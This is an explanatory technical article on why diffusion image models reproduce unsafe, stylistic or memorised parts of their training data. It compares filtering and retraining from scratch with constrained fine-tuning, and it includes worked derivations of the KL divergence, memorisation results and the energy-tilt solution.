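# Why diffusion models reproduce unwanted parts of their training data, and how fine-tuning differs from retraining from scratch

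## How a diffusion model is trained, and the two ways to repair one

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. It starts from a grid of random values, which a neural network called the denoiser turns into a picture over many small steps. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen. In a flow-matching model, the network learns the direction from noise towards an image instead of the noise itself, but the two designs are similar enough that both can be called diffusion models.

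Developers train the denoiser on a very large collection of captioned images, usually taken mostly from the web. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the aim of such generators as learning a probability distribution from a finite sample of images that is close enough to the real one to yield new, realistic samples. The learned distribution includes things the developers would rather leave out, such as explicit photographs, a particular painter's style, or sometimes a near copy of a single image. Developers can remove these in two ways. One is to take the unwanted images out of the dataset and train a new model from scratch. The other is to fine-tune the existing model, which means training it a little further under a constraint, so that it rarely produces unwanted output and its other output stays close to what it was.

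### From a photograph to noise and back

Take a photograph of a red bicycle against a white wall. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1 and then mix in random noise over 1,000 steps. The image at step t is

xₜ = aₜ · x₀ + bₜ · ε

where x₀ is the clean photograph, ε is a grid of random values from a standard normal distribution, and the two weights satisfy aₜ² + bₜ² = 1. Under their schedule the weights at step 100 come to about 0.95 for the photograph and 0.32 for the noise, so the bicycle is grainy but plain to see. At step 500 they are about 0.28 and 0.96, and only coarse shapes survive. By step 1,000 the photograph's weight is 0.006.

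Only the reverse process, which removes the noise, needs training. The software takes a photograph from the dataset, picks a step at random, generates some noise ε and mixes the two images with the formula above. The denoiser receives the mixture and the step number and outputs an estimate of ε. The software then measures the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise, adjusts the denoiser's weights to reduce it, and moves on to the next photograph. One network handles every noise level. The *Tutorial on Diffusion Models for Imaging and Vision* (2024) points out that training a separate denoiser for each level would take too much computation.

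A heavily noised image of a bicycle could equally be a noised image of something else. The denoiser's best output is therefore an average over all the possibilities, which leans towards whatever is most common in the dataset. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) explains that, up to a negative scale factor, this output approximates the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image. The score points in the direction in which a small change to the image would raise its probability fastest.

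To make a new picture, the software fills a grid with pure noise and treats it as step 1,000. The denoiser estimates the noise in it. The software subtracts a small part of that estimate (about one per cent around step 500), rescales the result slightly, adds a little fresh noise and repeats the process for the step below. After a thousand rounds, an image remains. It is normally a new image of a kind that the training data makes probable, rather than a copy of the bicycle photograph from the training set, and it may or may not have a bicycle in it.

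### Prompts, guidance and compression

To generate a bicycle on request, a diffusion model needs a text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into a list of numbers. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) feeds those numbers into the denoiser through cross-attention layers, which let each part of the image draw on the words most relevant to it. Training then runs as before, with the caption as an extra input. The text encoder is often frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the denoiser trains. The flow-matching model in *WaiT for the Signal* (2026), for instance, uses T5, a ready-made language model, as its text encoder. A developer who trains a denoiser from random weights may therefore still be using a text encoder that was trained beforehand.

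Most systems also exaggerate the prompt's influence. During training the software now and then replaces the caption with a blank (a tenth of the time in *WaiT for the Signal*), so that the same denoiser also learns to work without one. During generation it runs the denoiser twice, with and without the caption, and combines the two estimates. This is classifier-free guidance, and Ho and Salimans write it as

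ε̃(z, c) = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

where z is the noisy image, c the caption and w the guidance strength. If the captioned estimate for some pixel is 0.5 and the uncaptioned one 0.3, a strength of 2 gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9, well beyond either. A strength of zero leaves the captioned estimate alone. Raising it makes individual pictures better and the set of pictures less varied, so what users get is a sharpened version of the distribution that the model learned. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the technique.

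Training a diffusion model on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues put the figure for the most powerful pixel-based models of the time at 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor. Their alternative, latent diffusion, first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a smaller grid and expand it again. The denoiser then follows the same procedure as before, but on the smaller grid. With eightfold compression per side, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. Some recent autoencoders compress further. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes versions with 16-fold and 32-fold compression, trained on billions of images. One autoencoder can serve many denoisers, so a developer who retrains the denoiser can keep the autoencoder, as with the text encoder.

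### Where the training images come from

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the best-known open dataset of this kind. They started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted every image tag that had alt-text, the short description a browser shows when an image fails to load. They dropped images with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of data. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image, to remove English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. This cut about 50 billion images to just under 6 billion.

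No one could have looked at all the images. Buschek and Thorp calculate in *Models All The Way Down* that viewing each one for a second would take a person 781 years of ordinary working weeks. They also show that raising the CLIP cut-off by just 0.01 would have removed about 937 million image-caption pairs. The captions are a poor guide to what the images show, because many site owners write alt-text for search engines. A developer who searches the captions for unwanted pictures will miss those whose captions mention something else.

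DataComp CommonPool is larger still, with 12.8 billion image-text pairs. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) explains that its curators distribute it as a table of links, so every user has to download the images afresh. Raw web pairs contain spam, duplicates, mismatched text and unsafe content, and according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), developers typically clean them with automatic filters before training. These filters test for different things. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) reports a three-stage pipeline that reduced over 200 million web images to 140 million, and all three stages test technical or visual quality. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) includes basic safety requirements among its filters, for a corpus that mixes web, licensed and synthetic images. Software increasingly writes the captions too, as in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*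 (2025). These automated steps do not amount to inspecting the images, and Schuhmann and colleagues concede that current filters are likely to let harmful images through and remove harmless ones.

### What a developer may want to remove

The unwanted region is the set of possible images that a developer does not want the model to generate. Most of these images have never existed. Developers define the region in three different ways.

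The unwanted region may be a category of content. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) identify such content with LlavaGuard, an automatic classifier with nine categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, weapons or substance abuse, and self-harm. They also use LlavaGuard to measure the unsafe share of a dataset, which is the fraction of its images labeled "unsafe". Both the region and the share depend on the classifier and its policy, so they also score the generated images with three other classifiers.

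The unwanted content may instead be a named concept or style. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) deals with objects, artistic styles and characters, such as Van Gogh's style or the cartoon creature Pikachu. A name helps because a user can ask for the concept directly, and software can score a picture against phrases that describe it. The difficulty is that a repair aimed at Van Gogh can damage related painting styles that nobody objected to.

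The unwanted part may also be a handful of memorised images. Friedrich and colleagues cite earlier work in which diffusion models reproduced individual training pictures. The target is then a specific file and its near copies. The picture may be innocuous, and the objection may be to the copying or to the exposure of a private person. A test for copying compares the model's outputs with that file. Passing it is weak evidence about a whole category, because a model that no longer copies one explicit photograph may still generate new explicit images.

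### The two repairs and the standard for judging them

| | Filtering and retraining | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights in the denoiser | The weights of the trained model |
| Data | The whole training set, and a classifier or list that picks out the unwanted images | Prompts, example images or a classifier that identifies the unwanted region; the original dataset is not always necessary |
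| What changes | Every weight in the denoiser | The existing weights, often by a small correction |

Retraining repeats the work of the original training. For a fairly small 1.2-billion-parameter model, Friedrich and colleagues labelled 7.94 million images and then ran 100,000 training steps of 256 images each on eight H100 processors. They did that once for every version of the dataset they wanted to compare. Fine-tuning usually takes far less work, and it is the only option for someone who has the model but not the data. Fine-tuning a model to remove a named concept is called concept erasure or concept unlearning.

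Many fine-tuning methods use even fewer resources by training low-rank adapters. *LoRA* (2021) introduced these for language models. It freezes each trained weight matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. B usually starts at zero, so the adapted model begins identical to the original. After training, the developer can merge BA into the weights, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, so the adapter adds no computation when the model runs.

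Judging a repair requires knowing what model it should have produced. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) splits the training data into a forget set, which is to be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. A retain-only model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. By this standard, fine-tuning succeeds if the resulting model behaves like the retain-only model on every input. George and colleagues adopt the same standard and treat fine-tuning as a way to approximate the retain-only model with less compute.

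Filtering and retraining gives the retain-only model by definition, provided that the filter finds the whole forget set. Otherwise, the new model also trains on the images the filter missed. The forget set consists of actual files, whereas the unwanted region consists of possible outputs, so even a retain-only model may still be able to generate an image in the unwanted region.

"Behaves like" calls for a measure of distance between distributions, and the usual one is the KL divergence. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two distributions, then average those logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that images come in only two sorts, unwanted and other, and that unwanted ones make up 10% of the data but 1% of a model's output. Then

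D(data‖model) = 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.144 nats

D(model‖data) = 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.10) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.90) ≈ 0.071 nats

Two identical distributions would score zero. Otherwise, the two orders generally give different values. If the model never produces an unwanted image, D(data‖model) is infinite because, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* explains, the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator. D(model‖data) is ln(1/0.90), or about 0.105 nats.

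## Theory: why the training objective reproduces the whole distribution

The loss that trains a diffusion model measures how accurately the denoiser removes noise. Minimising it pushes the model to generate each kind of image, including unwanted kinds, about as often as that kind occurs in the training set, even though no term in the loss refers to these frequencies. This follows from a chain of results that connects the loss to the denoiser's best output, then to the score, and finally to the KL divergence between data and model.

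### From the loss to the score

Dividing the noisy image of the previous section by the photograph's weight leaves the clean image x plus noise with a standard deviation of σ:

y = x + σ · ε

Under the schedule of Ho and colleagues, σ is about 0.34 at step 100 and 3.4 at step 500. A denoiser that estimates the noise also yields an estimate of the clean image, because subtracting the noise from y leaves x. If f(y) is that estimate, the loss at one noise level is

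L(f) = average of ‖x − f(y)‖²

The double bars stand for the squared differences summed over all pixels, and the average is over training images and random noise. In a latent diffusion model, x is the compressed grid instead of the pixels, and the same argument applies.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, set out the steps from here. Fix one noisy image y. Let m(y) be the average of all the clean images that could have produced it, weighting each by its probability given y. For any estimate f(y), the expected squared error splits in two:

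average of ‖x − f(y)‖² = average of ‖x − m(y)‖² + ‖m(y) − f(y)‖²

The first part is uncertainty from the noise, and no network can reduce it. The second part is zero only if f(y) = m(y), so the best possible denoiser outputs this average.

For example, suppose that 90% of the images in a dataset are a single white pixel (+1) and 10% are a single black pixel (−1), and the denoiser receives y = 0. This value is equally far from both colours, so it gives no evidence for either one. The best output is therefore the average of the two colours weighted by their shares of the dataset, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

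The score follows from the same average. The probability density of y is a sum over clean images, each of which contributes its own probability times the height at y of a bell curve centred on it. Moving y slightly changes each bell curve at a rate of (x − y)/σ² times its height. Adding up these rates and dividing by the density of y gives

score at y = (m(y) − y) / σ²

A denoiser with the lowest possible loss gives the exact score of the noisy data at every noise level. In the one-pixel example with σ = 1, the score at y = 0 is 0.8, which points towards white.

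### From the score to the KL divergence

The score is the only information about the data that generation uses. If the score is exact at every noise level, each small step of noise removal turns the distribution of images at one level into the distribution at the next lower level, and the last step gives the data distribution. A real denoiser makes errors, so its output matches the data distribution only as closely as those errors allow.

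Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, proved an upper limit. They compare the entire path from noise to image under the exact score with the path under the model's score. The KL divergence between two sets of paths adds up the squared score errors along the way, plus a small term because generation starts from pure noise instead of very noisy data. Looking only at the final images discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence. The divergence between the final images is therefore no larger than the total for the paths. Kadkhodaie and colleagues write the result in terms of the denoising loss:

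D(data‖model) ≤ ∫ [L(f, σ) − L(m, σ)] · σ⁻³ dσ

The term in brackets is the denoiser's excess loss over the best possible denoiser at noise level σ. When the excess is zero at every noise level, the divergence is zero and the two distributions are identical. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising the average log-probability the model gives to the data, which is called maximum likelihood.

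The theorem's factor σ⁻³ puts great weight on low noise levels, but most developers use a different weighting because it produces better-looking pictures. Song and colleagues found that the theorem's weighting consistently improved likelihoods but slightly worsened the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that every commonly used diffusion loss is a weighted sum, over noise levels, of evidence lower bounds, which never exceed the log-likelihood. The weighting affects where a network with limited capacity makes its errors, but a network with unlimited capacity would reach the same minimum under any positive weighting, because m(y) is the best answer at each noise level separately.

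For samplers that add no fresh noise between steps, *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) shows that the divergence includes an extra term that the ordinary loss does not control. An exact score still gives the exact distribution, but a small loss is a weaker guarantee of a close match. Flow-matching models need no separate argument, because *Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective* (2026) derives their loss and the denoising loss from the same maximum-likelihood objective.

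### The unwanted part of the mixture

An explicit photograph and a picture of a bicycle enter the loss in the same way, as one squared error each. To see what this does to the model, split the data distribution into a wanted part W and an unwanted part U, where s is the unwanted share:

p(x) = (1 − s) · W(x) + s · U(x)

Adding noise blurs each part separately, so the noisy data is a mixture with the same shares. Taking the gradient of its logarithm gives

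score of the mixture = (1 − r) · (score of W) + r · (score of U)

where r is the probability, given the noisy image y, that y came from the unwanted part. Friedrich and colleagues found an unsafe share of 1.2% in their unfiltered dataset, so take s = 0.012. In almost pure noise, the two parts look alike and r is close to 0.012 everywhere. Further down, some noisy images begin to resemble unwanted pictures. If y is 100 times likelier under U than under W, then r = 1.2/(1.2 + 0.988), or about 55%, and the unwanted part dominates the direction of the next step. Near the end, r is almost always close to 0 or 1. Averaged over all noisy images, it equals 1.2% at every level, and that is the share of generated images that an exact sampler places in the unwanted region.

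Retraining on perfectly filtered data would set s to zero and leave only the score of W. Some fine-tuning methods aim to cancel the second term in a trained model with an energy tilt.

The divergence shows how strongly the objective resists a lower share. Cutting the unwanted region's share to zero makes the divergence infinite, as in the earlier example. Suppose instead that the model cuts the share tenfold, to 0.12%, and is otherwise perfect:

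D(data‖model) = 0.012 · ln(0.012/0.0012) + 0.988 · ln(0.988/0.9988) ≈ 0.017 nats

Cutting the share of unwanted material tenfold lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.024 bits per image, and a millionfold cut lowers it by about 0.15 nats (0.22 bits). By comparison, the best model that Song and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs, used 2.83 bits for each of an image's 3,072 colour values, or about 8,700 bits per image. Maximum likelihood therefore favours the true share so slightly that small errors elsewhere in the model could easily outweigh the difference. A model can also, in principle, produce far less unwanted material and still fit its data almost as well.

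The penalty for the reverse error is also small. If a filtered dataset contains no unwanted images and the model still generates them 1.2% of the time, the divergence is −ln(1 − 0.012), or about 0.012 nats. Filtering therefore removes the training signal for generating such images but adds little penalty for generating them.

### Prompts and guidance

A share of 1.2% may sound negligible, but few people use an image generator without a prompt. A model that learns from captions imitates the distribution of images given the caption, and by Bayes' rule the unwanted share of that distribution depends on who uses the words. Suppose that a prompt is 50 times likelier as a caption for an unsafe image than for a safe one. The unsafe share of its outputs is then

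(0.012 × 50) / (0.012 × 50 + 0.988 × 1) ≈ 38%

Guidance strengthens this effect. Ho and Salimans's formula adds (1 + w) times the gradient of log p(c|y), the log-probability of the caption given the noisy image, to the unconditional score. This amounts to raising the caption's likelihood to the power 1 + w. At w = 1, a prompt that is 50 times more likely among unsafe images than safe ones acts like one that is 2,500 times more likely, and the share of unsafe outputs rises from 38% to 97%.

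| How much likelier the prompt is among unsafe images | 1.2% of data unsafe | 0.12% of data unsafe | 1.2% of data unsafe, guidance strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as likely | 0.12% | 0.012% | 0.012% |
| Equally likely | 1.2% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 10 times | 11% | 1.2% | 55% |
| 50 times | 38% | 5.7% | 97% |
| 200 times | 71% | 19% | 99.8% |

Guidance can also make outputs safer when the prompt seldom accompanies unsafe images, as in the top row. The last column is only a rough guide, because a sampler that follows the guided score does not draw exactly from the sharpened distribution. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, note that guidance makes the likelihood worse. A developer who uses guidance is deliberately sampling from a different distribution than the one the training objective targets.

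As the middle column shows, cutting the share of unsafe data tenfold cuts unsafe output tenfold for an ordinary prompt, but by less than a factor of four for a prompt with a ratio of 200. Under this model, partial filtering helps least for the prompts that someone would choose in order to get unsafe images.

### A perfect fit would only copy

So far, this section has treated the training data as a smooth distribution, but a model is trained on a finite set of files. The model with the lowest possible loss on those files would generate only copies of them.

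For a finite dataset, the average m(y) is a weighted sum of the training images. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) shows that a sampler that follows this average ends at an exact copy of a training image. The weight of each image falls off exponentially with its squared distance from the noisy image, divided by 2σ². If the squared distances to two training images differ by 10, the nearer one gets 61% of the weight at σ = 3.4 and practically all of it at σ = 0.34. When one image has slightly more weight at high noise, the sample moves closer to it, which increases that image's weight further.

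A model that perfectly minimised the training objective on Friedrich and colleagues' 7.94 million images would, without a prompt, return a copy of one of their 96,000 unsafe images 1.2% of the time. Filtering out those images before training would reduce its unsafe output to zero, but the model would still be useless because it could never produce a new picture.

Early studies of memorisation showed that real models sometimes come close to this. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained models on 300 and 3,000 celebrity faces and found full copies of training images in the output of both. When they used the whole face dataset, the closest matches were very similar but not identical, and they detected no copying by a model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection. However, Stable Diffusion reproduced some of its training images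 even though it had seen over two billion, and it also combined foregrounds and backgrounds from different ones. The researchers searched only 12 million of those images for matches, so they probably undercounted the copies.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) offered duplication in the training data as an explanation for the anomaly. They took the 350,000 training examples with the most duplicates and generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in all. They treated at least ten nearly identical images out of the 500 as a sign of memorisation, since different starting noise normally gives different pictures. From Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen they recovered over a hundred near-exact replicas, including a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz that they could retrieve with her name alone. They cite earlier work which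 found that duplicated examples are orders of magnitude more likely to be memorised than others. A picture that occurs a thousand times has a thousand times the weight in the loss, so for that picture even a huge dataset can behave like a small one.

The search shows that copying happens, but it cannot give the rate for ordinary images because it focused on where copying was most likely. It also used a strict definition of memorisation, under which a new, recognisable photograph of Barack Obama did not count because no training image was close to it pixel by pixel.

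### Why trained models generalise instead

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested whether a denoiser learns more than its individual training images. They split a dataset of faces into two sets with no images in common, trained one network on each, and generated images from both, starting from the same noise. With up to 100 images per set, each network reproduced its own training images. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of those images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in either training set.

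At that size, the particular files hardly matter. If a developer deletes some of the pictures in a category but leaves many similar ones, a model trained on the remaining data will probably be similar. Fixing the problem requires changing the category's share of the training data.

One reason networks don't reach the perfect, copying solution is that developers stop training too early. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces. Good images appeared after about 100,000 training steps regardless of the dataset's size. Copying began later, at roughly 300 steps per training image, so the gap between the two widened as the dataset grew. At that rate, copying starts after about 300,000 steps with a thousand images and almost ten million with 32,768.

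Larger datasets still postponed copying when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset in every step, so that each network had trained on each of its images equally often. Repetition therefore does not explain the delay. They suggest that the score of a finite dataset has a smooth component, close to the true score, and a jagged one that depends on the individual files, and that networks learn the smooth component first. The figure of 300 comes from one small network and would not carry over to a large one, but as a rough indication of scale, applying it to Friedrich and colleagues' dataset gives over two billion steps, compared with the 100,000 they ran.

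Marion and Wu confirmed the linear relationship on CIFAR-10. They also found that larger models begin copying sooner, although their best images before that point are better than those of smaller models. They think early stopping and this linear delay largely explain why large models seldom copy, and that the open question is what the models learn before copying begins. By contrast, *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes it as unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise.

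Part of the disagreement is about what counts as generalising. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art models remove noise from their training images more accurately than from unseen ones, and that the gap grows during training even when no generated picture is a copy. A model can therefore retain information about its training images without ever reproducing one. The absence of copies is good evidence that a model does not reproduce images verbatim, but much weaker evidence that it has become independent of its training set.

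Network design also matters. Many denoisers use convolutional layers, which compute each output pixel from a small neighbourhood and apply the same rule everywhere in the image. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under those two restrictions. It pulls each patch of the image towards some training patch, and distant patches can follow different training images, so the result is a mosaic. There are exponentially many possible mosaics, and almost none of them are in the dataset. With only the patch size at each noise level fitted, their formula predicted individual outputs of trained convolutional networks with a median r² of about 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. For a network with self-attention, which links distant parts of an image, the figure was 0.77.

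*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) extended this to modern architectures and found where copying begins. In the theory, the model estimates each pixel from limited information about the noisy image by inferring which training image lies behind it. If that information exceeds the logarithm of the number of training images, it can identify a single image, and the model copies. Otherwise the model blends many. For 7.94 million images the threshold is about 16 nats, or 23 bits, just enough to give each image its own number. The patch-based version closely matched the outputs of transformers and networks with self-attention early in training, with r² around 0.9. The match slowly declined after 10 to 30 passes through the data, so the theory describes fully trained versions of these networks less well.

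### Unwanted images that no training image shows

Generalisation makes diffusion models useful, but it also means that filtering the training data may not prevent all unwanted outputs. A network that can combine patches, objects and styles in new ways can combine harmless ones into an unwanted picture.

Suppose 2% of the images in a filtered dataset show a knife and 1% show a frightened person. The filter removed every image that showed both, so the filtered distribution gives the combination zero probability. A denoiser that has learned the two elements as independent will still produce the combination in 0.02% of images. This adds only 0.0002 nats to the divergence, so the objective does almost nothing to prevent it. A prompt that names both elements could then make the combination appear in most of the output.

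Controlled experiments suggest when models can generate such combinations. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained models on some cells of a grid covering every combination of certain visual properties, then tested them on the rest. The number of distinct combinations in training mattered more than the number of images. If that carries over to web data, a large and varied dataset prepares a model well to fill in missing cells. A filter that removes one cell would leave the neighbouring ones, from which the model could reconstruct it.

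Adding scores is one way to generate combinations that were absent from the training data. Scores are gradients of log probabilities, so adding two of them corresponds to multiplying two probabilities, and the product is large only where both properties are present. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) studies this with separate models, such as one trained on a particular dog and one on oil paintings. Combining their scores can produce an oil painting of the dog, which was in neither training set and which neither model may be able to generate alone. A single text-conditioned model does not explicitly add scores, but *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) found signs that pretrained models already contain unseen combinations in the shape of their learned distributions. That work assumes the model has learned each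 element and lacks only the combination.

Under this assumption, a model cannot compose content from visual details that are missing from its training data. Filtering should therefore work better against content whose visual details occur nowhere else in the data, such as explicit anatomy, than against content that is offensive because of how it arranges ordinary things, as in many hateful or humiliating scenes.

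### Predicting rates in real models

Friedrich and colleagues use maximum likelihood to explain why the unsafe share of the training data matters. Their results agree with it in direction but not in amount. When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, they measured 20.6% unsafe output on a set of prompts that was nine-tenths adversarial. In the Bayes calculation, that corresponds to prompts about 21 times more likely among unsafe images than among safe ones. With the same ratio, an unsafe share of 9.6% should give about 69% unsafe output, but they measured 26.4%. With no unsafe training images, the formula gives zero, but they still measured a substantial rate of unsafe output.

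These figures do not refute the mathematics, because the calculation needs inputs that nobody has measured for a real model. Each prompt has its own ratio, and a text encoder may treat an unusual prompt like a more common one with a different ratio. Guidance also changes the output, and the model can combine concepts into unsafe images that no count of the training data would include. If a quarter of the prompts had very high ratios and the rest very low ones, the average rate of unsafe output would level off near 25% however much unsafe data the developer added. With a different mix of prompts, it could level off at 10% or 70%, and the theory is equally consistent with all three results.

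## Theory: what constrained fine-tuning aims at, and when it equals retraining

Fine-tuning can make a model rarely produce unwanted images but ruin its other outputs, for example by making it answer every prompt with the same grey square. George and colleagues therefore define the goal before they choose a training method. They aim for the distribution closest to the pre-trained model's among all those that sufficiently suppress the unwanted concept. This problem has an exact solution, which under ideal conditions is also the distribution that retraining on filtered data would produce.

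### The constrained problem

The definition uses a number for how strongly an image shows the unwanted concept, which George and colleagues call the energy, E(x). A harmless image has zero energy. In the simplest version, every unwanted image has an energy of 1 and every other image has 0, so the average energy of a model's outputs is the fraction that are unwanted.

Let q be the pre-trained model's distribution of images for a given prompt, and p the fine-tuned model's. The problem is to choose p so as to

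minimise the average of D(p‖q) over prompts

subject to: average of E(x) over prompts and generated images ≤ δ

where δ is the developer's limit and the mix of prompts is fixed.

The fine-tuned model comes first in this KL divergence, whereas ordinary training puts the model second, so the divergence stays finite even when fine-tuning removes a kind of image altogether.

### Deriving the energy tilt

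Take a single prompt and suppose that there are only a few kinds of image. Kind i has probability qᵢ before fine-tuning, pᵢ afterwards, and energy Eᵢ. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the limit with a price, β, for each unit of energy. A second multiplier, λ, makes the probabilities add up to 1:

L = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + β · (Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ − δ) + λ · (Σ pᵢ − 1)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

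ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + 1 + β · Eᵢ + λ = 0

Solving for pᵢ, and choosing λ so that the total is 1, gives the energy tilt:

pᵢ = qᵢ · exp(−β · Eᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ qᵢ · exp(−β · Eᵢ)

A rearrangement in the appendix of *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) confirms that this is the minimum. For any p, the divergence D(p‖q) plus β times the average energy equals D(p‖tilt) − ln Z. Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the sum is smallest only when p is the tilt.

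If the pre-trained model already meets the limit, β is zero and the model stays the same. Otherwise, β takes the value at which the average energy is exactly δ. When there are many prompts, each has its own Z, but all share the same β. George and colleagues' proof requires that the new model generate only images that the pre-trained model could generate, and that at least one permitted distribution have an average energy strictly below δ.

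The same formula appears wherever developers fine-tune a generator towards a score while penalising its distance from the original, as in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025). Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues prove a version with several limits at once in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning* (2025). The exponent is then the sum of the scores, each weighted by its limit's multiplier. A developer could therefore set one limit for nudity and another for a painter's style.

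### A worked example

Suppose that a prompt yields three benign kinds of image at 50%, 25% and 15%, and an unwanted kind at 10%. The developer wants no more than 1% of the output to be unwanted. The multiplier must satisfy

0.1 · exp(−β) / (0.9 + 0.1 · exp(−β)) = 0.01

which gives exp(−β) = 1/11, so β = ln 11, or about 2.4.

| Kind of image | Pre-trained share | Energy | Share after multiplying by exp(−βE) | Final share |
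|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign A | 50% | 0 | 50% | 55% |
| Benign B | 25% | 0 | 25% | 27.5% |
| Benign C | 15% | 0 | 15% | 16.5% |
| Unwanted | 10% | 1 | 0.91% | 1% |

The fourth column adds up to 90.91%, and dividing each entry by that total gives the final shares. Each benign kind's share grows by a tenth, so A remains twice as common as B. The new distribution is 0.071 nats from the old one. If the developer had given all nine freed percentage points to C, the distance would have been 0.090 nats. Methods that redirect an erased concept to an anchor concept do something similar.

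The benign kinds keep their proportions only because they all have zero energy. A classifier's raw score is usually graded, so harmless images that look a little like the unwanted concept would get some energy too. If B had an energy of 0.1 and C an energy of 0.2, the same multiplier would give about 63% A, 25% B, 12% C and 1% unwanted. George and colleagues therefore set the energy to zero for every image whose score falls below a threshold.

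A developer also has to find β. Khalafi and colleagues adjust it during training by generating images, measuring how far the average is from the limit, and raising or lowering β accordingly. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) describes a way to estimate β from samples of the original model. In a one-dimensional test, the estimate was accurate when the sample was large enough. A large enough sample is harder to get for rare content, since a thousand images from a model with an unwanted share of 1.2% contain only about 12 unwanted ones. In practice, George and colleagues set the strength of the penalty by hand. They acknowledge that this solves a penalised version of the problem. That version doesn't fix δ in advance, so the developer has to measure the resulting share afterwards.

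### A limit on the average can fail on particular prompts

For a prompt that gave 90% unwanted images, the same multiplier cuts their weight from 90 to 90/11, or about 8.2, while the benign images keep their weight of 10. The unwanted share is then 8.2/18.2, or 45%. The tilt divides the odds of an unwanted image by 11 for every prompt, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 99, but odds of 9 to 1 fall only to 9 to 11.

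If 2% of all prompts are like this one and the rest never produce anything unwanted, the average unwanted share after the tilt is 0.9%. The model meets a limit of 1% even though nearly half the images for the worst prompts are unwanted. Bringing those prompts down to 1% would take a multiplier of ln 891, about 6.8, and move their distribution by 2.2 nats, 31 times as far as the first prompt had to move. Because the objective minimises the average distance, it leaves a high unwanted share wherever removal would require moving the distribution far.

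The average also depends on the mix of prompts the developer chose for fine-tuning. Someone who wants explicit images will type the worst prompts far more often than 2% of the time.

Language models have a similar problem, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one answer has a harm score of −10 and another has 5, and scores above zero are unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit on average harm despite the unsafe answer. They also fine-tuned a model that already met this limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the limit made it no safer. When they instead counted every negative score as zero, very safe answers could no longer offset unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe answers fell.

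George and colleagues' energy is never negative, which rules out that kind of offsetting. It still allows dilution, where many harmless prompts keep the average low despite a few bad ones. A separate limit for each prompt would prevent this, and the solution would then have a separate multiplier for each prompt, such as ln 11 and ln 891 here. However, the developer would need to estimate the unwanted share for every prompt, including prompts nobody has thought of. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), also on language models, limits the average because enforcing a limit on every response means training against the worst case, which it describes as brittle.

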